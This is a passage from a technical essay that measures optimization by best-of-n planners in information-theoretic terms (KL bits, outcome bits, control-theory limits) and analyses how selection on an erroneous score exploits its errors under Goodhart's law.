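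Only information that reaches the executed action helps stabilize the system. In the earlier sum of 16 numbers, choosing the best of 100 plans passed 0.28 bits into the first action, enough to stabilize a growth factor of at most 1.21. But in an unstable system, selection depends more on early actions, because their effects have longer to grow. With a growth factor of a = 1.5 and a long horizon, the first action accounts for 56% of the random variation in the final state, compared with 6% of the variation in the sum.

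Meeting the minimum isn't enough. Nair and Evans proved, as Kostina and colleagues recall, that a fixed way of dividing up the state fails under unbounded disturbances, however many divisions it has, because a disturbance eventually moves the state far outside the range the controller can handle. A planner with fixed proposals has the same problem. If a = 2 and each proposed push comes from a standard bell curve, the largest of 100 pushes averages 2.5. Once x is well beyond 2.5, doubling adds more than the planner can remove, and x keeps growing. With 10,000 samples, the average largest push rises only to about 3.9.

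Controllers can solve this problem by zooming. In the scheme of Kostina and colleagues, the one-bit message usually gives the sign of x, but occasionally it indicates whether x is still within the expected bound. If it isn't, the controller stops applying control and tests larger and larger bounds until one contains x. A planner can similarly widen its proposal distribution when the state is far from the target.

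Controlling a chaotic system also requires a minimum flow of information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to the logistic map, a one-line formula whose output looks random. Small differences in its state grow by an average of λ bits per step, a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. To keep the state in a small region, a controller that can only make small adjustments to the map must take in at least as many bits per step as the smallest λ those adjustments can produce.

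### Fifty bits that unlock a million

Each bit a controller observes can add more than one bit of influence. Suppose a machine accepts a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. If the password is right, it delivers the message, and otherwise it delivers only zeros. A controller that has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. If it observes the 50 bits of the password first, it can deliver any million-bit message.

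This doesn't break the KL ceiling, which limits how far selection can shift the distribution of actions and doesn't rise when the planner observes the password. A best-of-100 planner that draws passwords and messages uniformly at random can recognize a good plan only after drawing it, even if it knows the password. To be certain of delivering one particular message, it would need 1,000,050 KL bits of selection, 50 for the password and a million for the message, but it has at most 5.2. Even if any message will do, its 100 candidates include the right password only about once in 11 trillion rounds.

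When proposals depend on the state, a little selection can make observations much more useful. Suppose a trained policy reads the password correctly 1% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Each proposal then carries only 0.4 bits about the true password. If the planner draws 100 proposals and the score identifies the right one, it succeeds 63% of the time, and the password it chooses carries 31 bits. Yet selection has shifted the distribution of proposals by only 3.3 KL bits. The remaining bits come from the policy's observations, because selection picks out the correct readings from among the random guesses.

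The Touchette-Lloyd theorem also holds in the password example, but only because of how it defines B. Suppose we replace the message with a locked memory of a million random bits, which the controller can set to zero if it has the password. Looking at 50 bits then lets it remove a million bits of entropy. But B is also a million, because it covers the case where the password is always the same and a blind controller can use it. The theorem therefore gives only 1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50. If all passwords are equally likely, a blind controller removes about a billionth of a bit, so nearly all of the reduction comes from looking, and the theorem puts no useful limit on that gain.

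### From one step to many

The original theorem covers a single action. Bania calls the usual extension to many steps "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the sum of the separate mutual informations. Other strategies may exceed that sum, since it ignores correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. (Bania's statement of the one-step limit compares both controllers from the same starting distribution, and the two-string guessing game is a counterexample to it in that form.)

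Conditioning each step on the action history, as Touchette and Lloyd do, accounts for those correlations. If a planner's proposals depend only on that history, each round adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of new state information. The total over T rounds is at most T times that, which equals the upper bound on the KL bits.

Bania bounds the cost instead of the entropy. The advantage of any feedback strategy over the best open-loop plan is at most ρ(I), where I is the mutual information between all the actions and the whole trajectory, and ρ is a nondecreasing function with ρ(0) = 0. The result needs few assumptions, but it gives little idea of how much an observed bit can lower the cost, because ρ depends on the problem and can rise very steeply, as it would with the password. The bound is also awkward for a planner that samples, because random actions leave traces in the trajectory, so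 I can be positive even with the camera off.

Feedback also helps only if the controller's actions produce something to learn. In one of Bania's examples, a state starts at 1 and should be 0 after two moves, but the controller doesn't know whether its moves have their normal effect or the reverse. If both are equally likely, the best fixed plans are those whose two moves cancel out, which leaves an expected squared error of 1. Doing nothing is one such plan, so a planner that scores fixed plans has no reason to make a first move. If it stays put, it observes nothing new, and the best choice for the second step is to stay put again. The best feedback strategy makes any nonzero first move, sees which way the state went, and then moves the state to 0.

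Bania's remedy is to reward plans for the information they are expected to produce. A best-of-n planner with random proposals may not need it here, since its first move will almost never be exactly zero and even a tiny move reveals the sign. With noisy measurements, though, a tiny move would reveal very little, and a larger one wouldn't in itself improve the score, which depends only on the sum of the two moves. More samples bring that sum closer to zero but don't make the first move more informative.

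### Goals and optimal policies

A controller can remove entropy without reaching its goal. In the XOR game, a controller that always ends with the wrong value removes as much entropy as one that always ends with the right value. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on a robot's left or right, and the robot can also return to its charger. The robot can make the result completely predictable without looking by always returning to the charger, so the Touchette-Lloyd theorem cannot show that a robot that finds the apple has used any information.

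In 2026, researchers extended the theorem to goals. The simplest case compares a controller with a shuffled copy, which chooses each action equally often but pays no attention to the state. If the controller succeeds with probability s and the copy with probability b, the data-processing inequality gives

s · log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)) ≤ I(X;A).

A controller that always succeeds has s = 1, so its shuffled copy must succeed with probability at least 2^(−I). For the password, this bound is one chance in 2⁵⁰, which is exactly the shuffled copy's chance of success. The apple robot can succeed at most half the time without looking, so a robot that finds the apple 99% of the time must use at least 0.92 bits. If it proposes left and right equally often, it needs seven candidates per choice to reach 99%.

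In the general version, the goal can be a distribution of outcomes, such as a poker player's ideal mix of raising, calling and folding. This version needs a correction term when the controller doesn't meet the goal exactly.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers many steps and measures how much an optimal policy tells us about how the environment works, rather than about its current state. The environment has S states and m actions, and at first every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal for a given reward then provides exactly S · log₂ m bits of information about the environment, or 20 bits for 10 states and 4 actions.

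The proof again works by counting. There are m^S policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the result. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of m^S. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for finite, discounted and long-run average rewards.

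The 20-bit figure assumes that the observer starts out knowing almost nothing. Someone who already knew some physics would learn less from the policy. The figure also assumes that the policy is optimal, but a planner with few samples doesn't follow an optimal policy. Suppose a best-of-2 planner has a perfect model of the 10-state environment and proposes the four actions equally often. With only two candidates per choice, each choice reveals at most 0.28 bits. An observer who sees one choice in each state therefore learns at most 2.8 of the 20 bits, even though the model may contain everything needed for the optimal policy.

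## How does the count compare with measures that look only at outcomes?

Someone who watches only the robot and its apples can't count the planner's candidates, but they can still ask how likely such a good result would have been without the planner. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure this in *Optimization*, and *Measuring Optimization Power* set it out in more detail six weeks later. The measure is minus log₂ of the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's preferences as the one it achieved. A 20-bit optimizer can reach an outcome in about the top millionth of the possibilities.

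Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a working car, so the Corolla scores very highly, even though faster and safer cars are possible. We can apply the measure without knowing how the designers worked. Yudkowsky argues that results are often easier to predict anyway. For example, someone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue can be fairly sure of losing without foreseeing the final position.

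Counting all outcomes equally makes little sense if some are much more likely than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses the default distribution p, which gives each outcome its probability without optimization:

bits(x) = −log₂ (sum of p(y) over all outcomes y at least as good as x)

An action can lead to several outcomes, so its score is the average of bits(x) over those outcomes. When the default is the unselected baseline, bits(x) is the number of outcome bits.

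Suppose the baseline eats no apples in 50% of episodes, one in 30%, two in 15% and three in 5%. It eats at least two in 20% of episodes, so eating two scores 2.3 bits, and eating three scores 4.3. A planner that eats two apples half the time and three the other half averages 3.3 bits. The baseline averages 0.9 bits when we score it against itself, because lucky episodes score above zero and no episode scores below zero.

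For a single choice, the outcome measure can match the rank surprisal of the kept plan, but only if the score is perfect, each plan has exactly one result, the robot executes the whole plan, and the default is the proposal distribution. Under these conditions, the probability of a result at least as good as the one achieved equals the probability that a fresh draw scores at least as well as the kept plan, so the best of 128 plans averages 7.8 bits by either method.

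The two measures stop matching when chance also affects the results. Suppose luck adds as much variance to the results as differences between plans do. The best of 100 plans is still 2.51 standard deviations above the average plan, but its expected result is only 1.77 standard deviations above the average result. The outcome bits, measured at that expected result, fall from 7.4 to 4.7.

### From actions to distant results

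John Wentworth proved a general limit on what selection can achieve at a distance. Let A be an optimizer's output and Y some later result that depends on it. We compare their distributions with and without the optimizer, and can split the joint divergence in two ways:

KL(A and Y) = KL(A) + average KL(Y given A)

KL(A and Y) = KL(Y) + average KL(A given Y)

The world responds to a given output in the same way in both cases, so the last term of the first line is zero. Therefore

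KL(Y) = KL(A) − average KL(A given Y) ≤ KL(A).

The same argument applies to every step in a longer chain of causes, so KL bits can only stay the same or shrink at each step. The lost bits describe features of the output that the result does not reflect.

In a replanning loop, later actions depend on the results of earlier ones, so we can't treat the actions as a single output chosen before the world responds. We can instead let A be the whole history of states and actions. The final result depends on the history in the same way in both loops, so its divergence is at most the history's divergence, which is at most the loop's KL ceiling.

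*Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) applies the same two steps, the chain rule and then the data-processing inequality, to a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. It compares the same gambler facing two different sets of machines, so the terms for the gambler's choices cancel, leaving only the terms for the payouts. This is the reverse of the planner's case, where the terms for the world cancel and those for the planner's choices remain.

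The theorem limits how much selection can change the probability of a result, regardless of how large the result is. If pressing a button starts an avalanche, and the baseline presses it half the time, a planner needs only 1 KL bit to start the avalanche every time. Choosing which of a thousand equally likely paths the avalanche takes would require about 10 more bits.

### The fewest steps to an unlikely target

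Suppose the baseline reaches some target with probability p and the planner reaches it with probability s. If we record only whether each history reaches the target, the divergence can't increase, so

s · log₂(s/p) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(history).

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses this inequality for slot-machine histories, and it holds for any event. When s = 1, it reduces to

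log₂(1/p) ≤ KL(history).

A lemma in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the same result directly. For any set of outcomes B, the part of the divergence that comes from B is at least P(B) · ln(P(B)/Q(B)). If the planner always reaches the target, taking B to be the target gives P(B) = 1 and Q(B) = p.

Together with the ceiling on the loop, this gives a minimum number of rounds:

T ≥ log₂(1/p) / (KL bits per round).

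Suppose the baseline hits a target with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about once in a trillion episodes. A planner with n = 64 gets at most 4.58 KL bits per round, so it needs at least nine rounds (40/4.58 ≈ 8.7).

The nominal count provides a second limit. A plan can win only if the planner draws it, and the chance that it appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of being a single draw. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of any action by at most n, and T rounds multiply the probability of any history by at most n^T. This gives

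s ≤ n^T · p.

Both limits always hold, so the larger minimum applies. For the 2⁻⁴⁰ target and n = 64:

| Chance of reaching the target | Minimum rounds from KL bits | Minimum rounds from the nominal count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 7 |

The KL limit is much too loose for unreliable planners. It allows a 1% chance of success after one round, although the true chance is at most 64 in a trillion. It is the stricter limit only when the planner has to succeed nearly every time.

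A combination lock illustrates how close a planner can come to these minimums. A lock with ten dials and 16 settings per dial has 2⁴⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a planner that tries 64 random settings per dial, one dial per round, opens the lock in ten rounds with probability 85%. A lock with 20 dials and four settings per dial has the same number of combinations, but the planner takes 20 rounds and fails only about once in five million attempts.

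Average outcome bits can exceed the KL bits, because they also count luck. Under the baseline, the outcome measure in nats follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 if no two results tie. The cheapest way to raise its average to s nats is to stretch the distribution into an exponential with mean s, so

KL ≥ s − 1 − ln s nats.

Ties can only lower the average, so the bound still holds when s is above 1. An average of 40 outcome bits therefore takes at least 33.8 KL bits, or eight rounds with n = 64. That is one round fewer than it takes to hit a 40-bit target every time, because a few extremely lucky episodes can raise the average.

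### Bits that change nothing

By this inequality, a small count rules out a very unlikely result, but a large count doesn't imply one. If the planner opens the ten-dial lock and then spends 90 more rounds choosing the best of 64 arm movements that have no effect on the lock, those rounds can add 412 KL bits to the history but none to the result. In Wentworth's equation, all 412 are in the term that describes the actions given the result.

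Inferring selection from a single good result also needs care. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats such a result as strong evidence of an optimizer because it would be surprising without one. A commenter replied that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values. The inference should compare the probability of the actual result with and without optimization, rather than use the chance of doing at least that well by luck. For example, if every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer.

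The same thing can happen with best-of-n planning. A single random draw has a rank surprisal between 10 and 11 bits about once in 2,000 times. The best of 100,000 draws falls in that range less than once in 10²⁰ times, because it is almost always better. Someone who sees a 10-bit plan should therefore conclude that the planner either compared far fewer than 100,000 candidates or scored them badly.

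### Random actions or none?

Everything so far depends on the baseline. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair asked what it means for the world to continue "in the absence of" an optimizer. Is the optimizer's matter gone, or is it present but inactive? If it is present, what would count as doing nothing?

A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI connected to the world through a one-gigabit network link, this means treating all possible signals as equally likely. The commenter argued that this separates optimization from physical power, since a paralyzed person would lose no credit for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that random outputs can be very destructive, since a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. The commenter replied that a car with its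 controls "blindly fiddled with" is precisely a car directed by zero intelligence.

This choice matters a lot in the arena with a cliff edge. The hand-designed random agent of Rahtz and colleagues fell off in about half its episodes, so staying on the platform counts as about 1 bit relative to that agent. Relative to a robot that stands still, staying on the platform counts as 0 bits, because that robot never falls. It also never eats an apple, so eating even one would count as infinitely many bits. The KL bits would be infinite too, and the inequality would no longer set a minimum.

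Standing still is the natural baseline for deciding whether to switch the robot on. The unselected baseline is better for measuring how much scoring contributes, because it keeps every action the planner could choose and removes only the scoring.

Baselines are harder to construct when there is no separate scoring step to remove. A comment on *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, quotes Demski on a friend driving someone to the airport. The passenger can't predict each turn but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's skill, we imagine a driver who turns at random, although the passenger never expected random turns to lead to the airport. Demski calls this baseline "rather artificial" because it requires forgetting the driver's purpose while keeping every other belief fixed. With a best-of-n planner, we can remove the scoring step and run the baseline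 instead of imagining it.

### Ranks ignore how much better a result is

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* that an AI could find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better. He wrote that such an AI "is not one to fear". Commenters answered that the measure is correct and the problem has little room for improvement. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the maximum value, a planner needs only 1 bit to get one of them, and 100 more bits can add at most 1% of the maximum.

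That answer works for a definite result, but averaging over uncertain results causes a worse problem. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes of value 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. The table compares three ways of acting:

| Action | Expected value | Average outcome bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always get the outcome worth 3 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Leave the default alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
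| Get 0 or 4 with equal chance | 2.00 | 0.79 |

Average outcome bits reverse the correct ranking of the actions, so a designer who used them to compare controllers would prefer the gamble, even though it does worse than doing nothing.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for how much outcomes differ in value. Its alternative measures each value relative to the worst outcome, then bases the score on the share of the default's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the outcome worth 4 provides 4/7 of the total, for a score of 0.81 bits. The score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the same achievement scores 1.58 bits. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches the original rank measure, although the essay states that it can become arbitrarily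 low.

The sequel is about whether any formula could do better. It requires a measure that varies continuously, doesn't depend on the units or zero point of value, is zero when expected value doesn't change, and rises with expected value. The score of an uncertain result must also be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The sequel proves that only rescaled versions of expected value meet all these conditions, and these would give a designer little information beyond expected value itself.

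Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the averaging condition. It measures positive optimization by the smallest divergence from the default that would achieve at least the same expected value. To match the action that always gets 3 in the example, it is enough to change the odds of the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This costs 0.14 bits, whereas forcing the middle outcome every time takes 1.58 KL bits. Most of the forced action's divergence is therefore unnecessary. (Garrabrant's formula takes the divergence in the opposite direction from KL bits. In the usual direction, the minimum is 0.12 bits.)

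This idea is close to the limit on gain per KL bit, which also compares a selection method with the one that does equally well using the fewest KL bits. But the sequel considers only a single act of optimization. It suggests sequences as future work, and replanning would need that extension.

### Easy environments

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally accessible buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though it is no harder to press. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score can depend more on the surroundings than on the agent.

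The right default distribution partly solves this. Tacos are rare in deserts, so getting one there scores more bits, as it should. The unselected baseline makes this correction automatically because its plans run in the same environment as the planner's. If an apple lies in the robot's path, the robot will often eat it under an unselected plan too, so the planner scores few bits.

A result can be very unlikely by chance and still be easy to find by search. Shane Legg argued in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead the search away from it. Yudkowsky replied that a problem's difficulty, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used are three different things.

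A commenter named Toby gave a sharper example, which also appears under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's essays. One program must output 10 million bits in which neighbouring bits never differ, and another must output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first problem, all zeros and all ones, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The song counts as fewer bits because far more strings would qualify, although it seems much harder to write.

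Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks easy because people see the pattern immediately, but that someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. Another commenter pointed out that the problem would become easy again if the tester graded each attempt.

Best-of-n planning supports both replies. If the score counts matching neighbours, a planner can choose each of the 10 million bits from 40 random candidates, using 400 million samples with about one chance in 100,000 of making any mistake. With a pass-or-fail score, it would have to try about 2^9,999,999 whole strings. The outcome measure is the same in both cases because its baseline doesn't use the score, so it can't reflect how much the score helps the planner.

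A designer can also inflate outcome bits by adding useless options. Suppose we change the proposal distribution so that nine plans in ten leave the robot standing still throughout the episode. A one-round baseline then succeeds a tenth as often, and any success by the planner counts for 3.3 more bits, even if the robot behaves exactly as before. Tim Tyler, an early critic of the measure, similarly argued that raising the size limit on programs for compressing the human genome from one gigabyte to ten greatly enlarges the search space but probably makes the task no harder.

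### Power and effort

Tyler mainly objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Under *Optimization*, Tyler wrote that if time and resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which checks every option. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong replied that the measure includes resources indirectly, because a real machine that tries to check everything will run out of time and achieve nothing. Tyler answered that exhaustive search then gets different scores when it runs for ten minutes and for ten years, so the score describes a machine with a particular budget, not the algorithm. Armstrong accepted that reading.

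Yudkowsky had proposed dividing the bits by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* concedes that this is "very naive". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second is probably much better designed. With blind sampling of whole plans, going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many samples.

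Dividing by time has its own problem, because faster hardware raises the score. In *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of the original essay, a commenter suggested measuring bits per second. The reply was that the score would then be proportional to clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold doesn't make it intelligent. Similarly, a planner on a faster computer can complete more rounds per second without selecting any better in each one.

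A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* draws a clearer distinction between power and effort. *Power* is a mind's effect on the world as seen from outside, regardless of how its search works. *Effort*, also called optimization pressure, depends on the particular search and is roughly the number of rounds times the resources each round uses. In Demski's terms, power is a property of the controller, and effort is a property of the selector inside it.

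The sample count measures effort. In the earlier 16-step task, three loops each sampled 1,600 plans, but their results ranged from 7.4 to 77 outcome bits depending only on the horizon. Effort can also keep growing after the outcome bits have reached their maximum. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporizes the coin, then builds an energy-collecting structure around the Sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. The outcome still counts for only about 1 bit, since a fair coin would have avoided heads half the time.

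Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's advice to count lines of code as "lines spent" rather than lines produced. The sample count likewise measures effort used, but only part of it. Deep Blue's programmers built it once and could then win many games with little further work, while the machine had to search again in every game. The sample count covers only the search that a planner repeats in each round. If a trained policy supplies the proposals, the sample count omits the work of training it, and so do the outcome bits, since the unselected baseline uses the same policy.

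## What happens to the bits when the planner's score is wrong?

A planner with a useless score still keeps one plan in 100, so its nominal count is still 6.6 bits per round. If the score depends only on the plan, its KL bits don't change either. What changes is the property of the plans that selection acts on. We can write

score = true value + error,

and a plan can win by being high in either part.

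### The share that reaches true value

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations a and b. The correlation between score and true value is then r = a/√(a² + b²). Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, work out what selection achieves in this case. Among plans whose score is w above average, the average true value is only r²·w above average. The best of n scores is M·√(a² + b²) above average, where M is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. Multiplying the two gives

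expected gain in true value = r²·M·√(a² + b²) = r·M·a.

With 100 samples, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the kept plan's advantage over the average plan from 2.51 standard deviations to 1.25, and the outcome bits from 7.4 to 3.3. A planner with a perfectly accurate score would do as well with six samples. The planner with r = 0.5 would need about two million samples to reach 2.51 standard deviations.

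Selection shifts the true value by r·M standard deviations and the error by √(1 − r²)·M. The number of bits needed for a shift grows with its square, so to first order a share r² of the bits acts on true value and the rest acts on error. For r = 0.5, this is 1.1 bits on true value and 3.4 on error. Selection also narrows both distributions, which raises the figures to about 1.2 and 3.6. The remaining 0.4 of the 5.2 KL bits comes from dependence between true value and error, since a selected plan with a low true value must have a large error.

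The table applies the same formula to a single choice among 100 plans and to the earlier 16-step task, where the planner chooses one action at a time. In that task, r is the correlation between an action's score and its real contribution to the total.

| Correlation r | Share r² | Outcome bits, one choice | Outcome bits, 16 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.4 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 6.4 | 63 |
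| 0.7 | 49% | 4.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Outcome bits fall more slowly than r² because even an average result counts as 1 bit. This matters less over 16 choices, where the 22 bits left at r = 0.5 are 29% of the original 77, close to the 25% that r² would give.

r² is also the fraction of the planner's predicted gain that is real. At r = 0.5, the kept plan scores 5.0a above average but is worth only 1.25a more than average, a quarter of the predicted gain. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, proves that some overestimation is to be expected even if the model is right on average about every individual plan. The kept plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, whose score is right on average and whose true value is at least that of the kept plan. So, on average, the kept plan's score can't be below its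 true value.

Comparing predicted returns with actual returns is therefore a useful test. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports this comparison for a controller trained to swing up a jointed pendulum. The two differed little over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that this was probably due to the short prediction horizon, and that replanning may have helped.

If the errors are independent from one evaluation to the next, a planner can gain by considering fewer plans and scoring each one several times. Scoring 25 plans four times each and keeping the best average takes as many evaluations as scoring 100 plans once. At r = 0.5, averaging four scores raises the correlation to 0.76. The nominal count falls from 6.6 to 4.6 bits, but the expected gain rises from 1.25 to 1.49 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't help if the model makes the same error each time it scores a plan.

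### When large errors are common

With independent normal errors, more samples always help a little. True value keeps rising as selection on the score gets stronger, even though the correlation between score and true value goes to zero among the highest-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

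Other errors can cancel the benefit of selection entirely. Suppose half of all plans work and have a true value of 1, and the rest fail and have a true value of 0. The planner's score is this value plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that the kept plan works for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution is an exponential that extends in both directions, and the Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails.

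| Error | Best of 5 | Best of 100 | Limit for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Laplace | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy | 63% | 52% | 50% |

With Cauchy errors, sampling five plans works best. Keeping the best of 100 plans selects 5.2 bits, measured by KL divergence, whatever the error distribution. Of those bits, 0.66 affect whether the plan works when the errors are normal, 0.16 when they are Laplace and less than 0.001 when they are Cauchy.

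A plan that scores 100 either works, with an error of 99, or fails, with an error of 100. Under a normal distribution, an error of 100 is vastly less likely than one of 99, so the plan almost certainly works. Under a Laplace distribution, it is less likely by a factor of 2.7. The same factor applies to every pair of large errors one unit apart, so the success rate levels off. Under a Cauchy distribution, the two errors are almost equally likely, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of whether the plan works. A plan's chance of working under this distribution peaks at 72%, when its score is 1.6.

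Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general rule for bounded true values and errors independent of them. As n grows, if the error's tail falls faster than an exponential, best-of-n approaches the highest possible true value. If the tail falls like an exponential, the gain levels off, and if it falls more slowly, true value returns to the average of the proposal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for choosing at random among all options above a score threshold. Their result for light-tailed errors also covers true values with no upper limit, where the true value of the chosen option grows without limit as the threshold rises.

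Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score language-model answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but warn that errors in practice probably depend on true value, which can make even normally distributed errors harmful. Gui and colleagues show that if the error varies most for options with low true value, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. This happened in one of their simulations even though the score ranked most pairs of options correctly.

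A difference in spread between good and bad options has the same effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a formula for the number of samples at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one:

n* = exp( (difference in mean score)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviation)²) ).

Suppose good plans score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while bad plans score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives about 3,000 samples of each kind as the point where the best bad plan scores as high, on average, as the best good one. But the formula uses the approximation √(2 ln n), which is too high at this size, and accurate expected maxima give about 18,000. The chance that the kept plan is good starts to fall much earlier, because a score of 3.6 is the strongest evidence that a plan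 is good, and higher scores are weaker evidence. If good and bad plans are equally common, that chance peaks at about 87% with roughly 25 candidates and falls to about 83% with 300.

Gui and colleagues prove that tests with few samples can't rule out a decline when the planner draws more. A fault that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 scores changes the average result of best-of-100 by at most 1% of the range of true values, but it can dominate the average result of best-of-10,000.

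In a test of 13 scoring models on five kinds of language task, with 32 answers per question, answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. With one of these models, accuracy was highest at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32.

### Guarantees that don't assume a particular error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make no assumption about the shape of the error or its dependence on true value. They assume only that scores and true values lie between 0 and some maximum R, and that the root-mean-square error over the proposal distribution is ε. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of an ideal choice by at most

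R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

Here C measures how rarely the proposal distribution produces the ideal choice. For a single ideal plan with probability p, C = 1/p.

The first term falls as n grows because the planner is more likely to draw a good plan. The second term grows because selection can make any plan up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. If ε is 0.01, the plan kept from 100 samples has an average error of at most 0.1. With 10,000 samples the limit rises to 1, which is too loose to be useful when true values lie between 0 and 1.

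The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). By this bound, each extra bit of selection is safe only if the designer reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8. The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss grows as √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, but with independent normal errors it doesn't grow at all.

They also propose a method whose guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. It makes a candidate's chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so a slightly higher score can't take all the probability. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n first improved and then got worse as n rose, while this method kept its gains.

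Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, get a bound that stays finite as n grows. They first convert both the score and the true value to ranks between 0 and 1, so an error that leaves the order of the plans unchanged doesn't count. Let e be the largest difference between a plan's two ranks, and let C and C′ be one divided by the probability of drawing a plan with the top true value and the top score respectively. The shortfall of best-of-n is then at most

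e · (√C + √C′) + 2·√( ½ · ln(1 + (C′ − 1)/n) ).

More samples shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. One drawback is that e depends on the single worst-ranked plan, whereas Huang and colleagues use an average. The bound is also weak for small planners. If we treat the apple agent's 201 plans as equally likely, the second term alone is 1.37 at 128 samples, more than the whole range of ranks, even if every score is correct.

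Aminian and colleagues also study a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(β·score). For 100 candidates and β = 2, this rule applies at most 2.8 KL bits of selection, compared with 5.2 for ordinary best-of-100. In their experiments on harmless answers, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n when the scoring model was weak. The softer rule reduced the damage because many of the bits it removed were selection for the scoring model's errors.

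### What replanning repairs

Replanning corrects mistakes about where the system is, but not mistakes in the score. Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres, and its model overestimates the length of every step by 10%. If it executes one plan to the end, it stops 0.9 metres short. If it then checks its position and replans, it ends up within 0.1 metres of the target. But if its score puts the target a metre too far to the left, the robot will miss by a metre however often it replans.

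The effect of selecting on a wrong score can depend on whether the errors persist. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 competing firms whose performance was skill plus luck. Skill was 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution and each firm kept its luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. When every firm drew new luck each period, the share kept rising.

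A firm whose luck changes each period has to pass many separate tests to survive, while a firm with permanent luck passes the same test repeatedly. The same distinction applies to a planner that keeps the rest of its old plan as a candidate. A plan that survives five rounds has passed five separate tests if each new observation changes the errors in the scores. But if the model overrates the plan for the same reason each time, surviving five rounds is hardly better evidence than surviving one.

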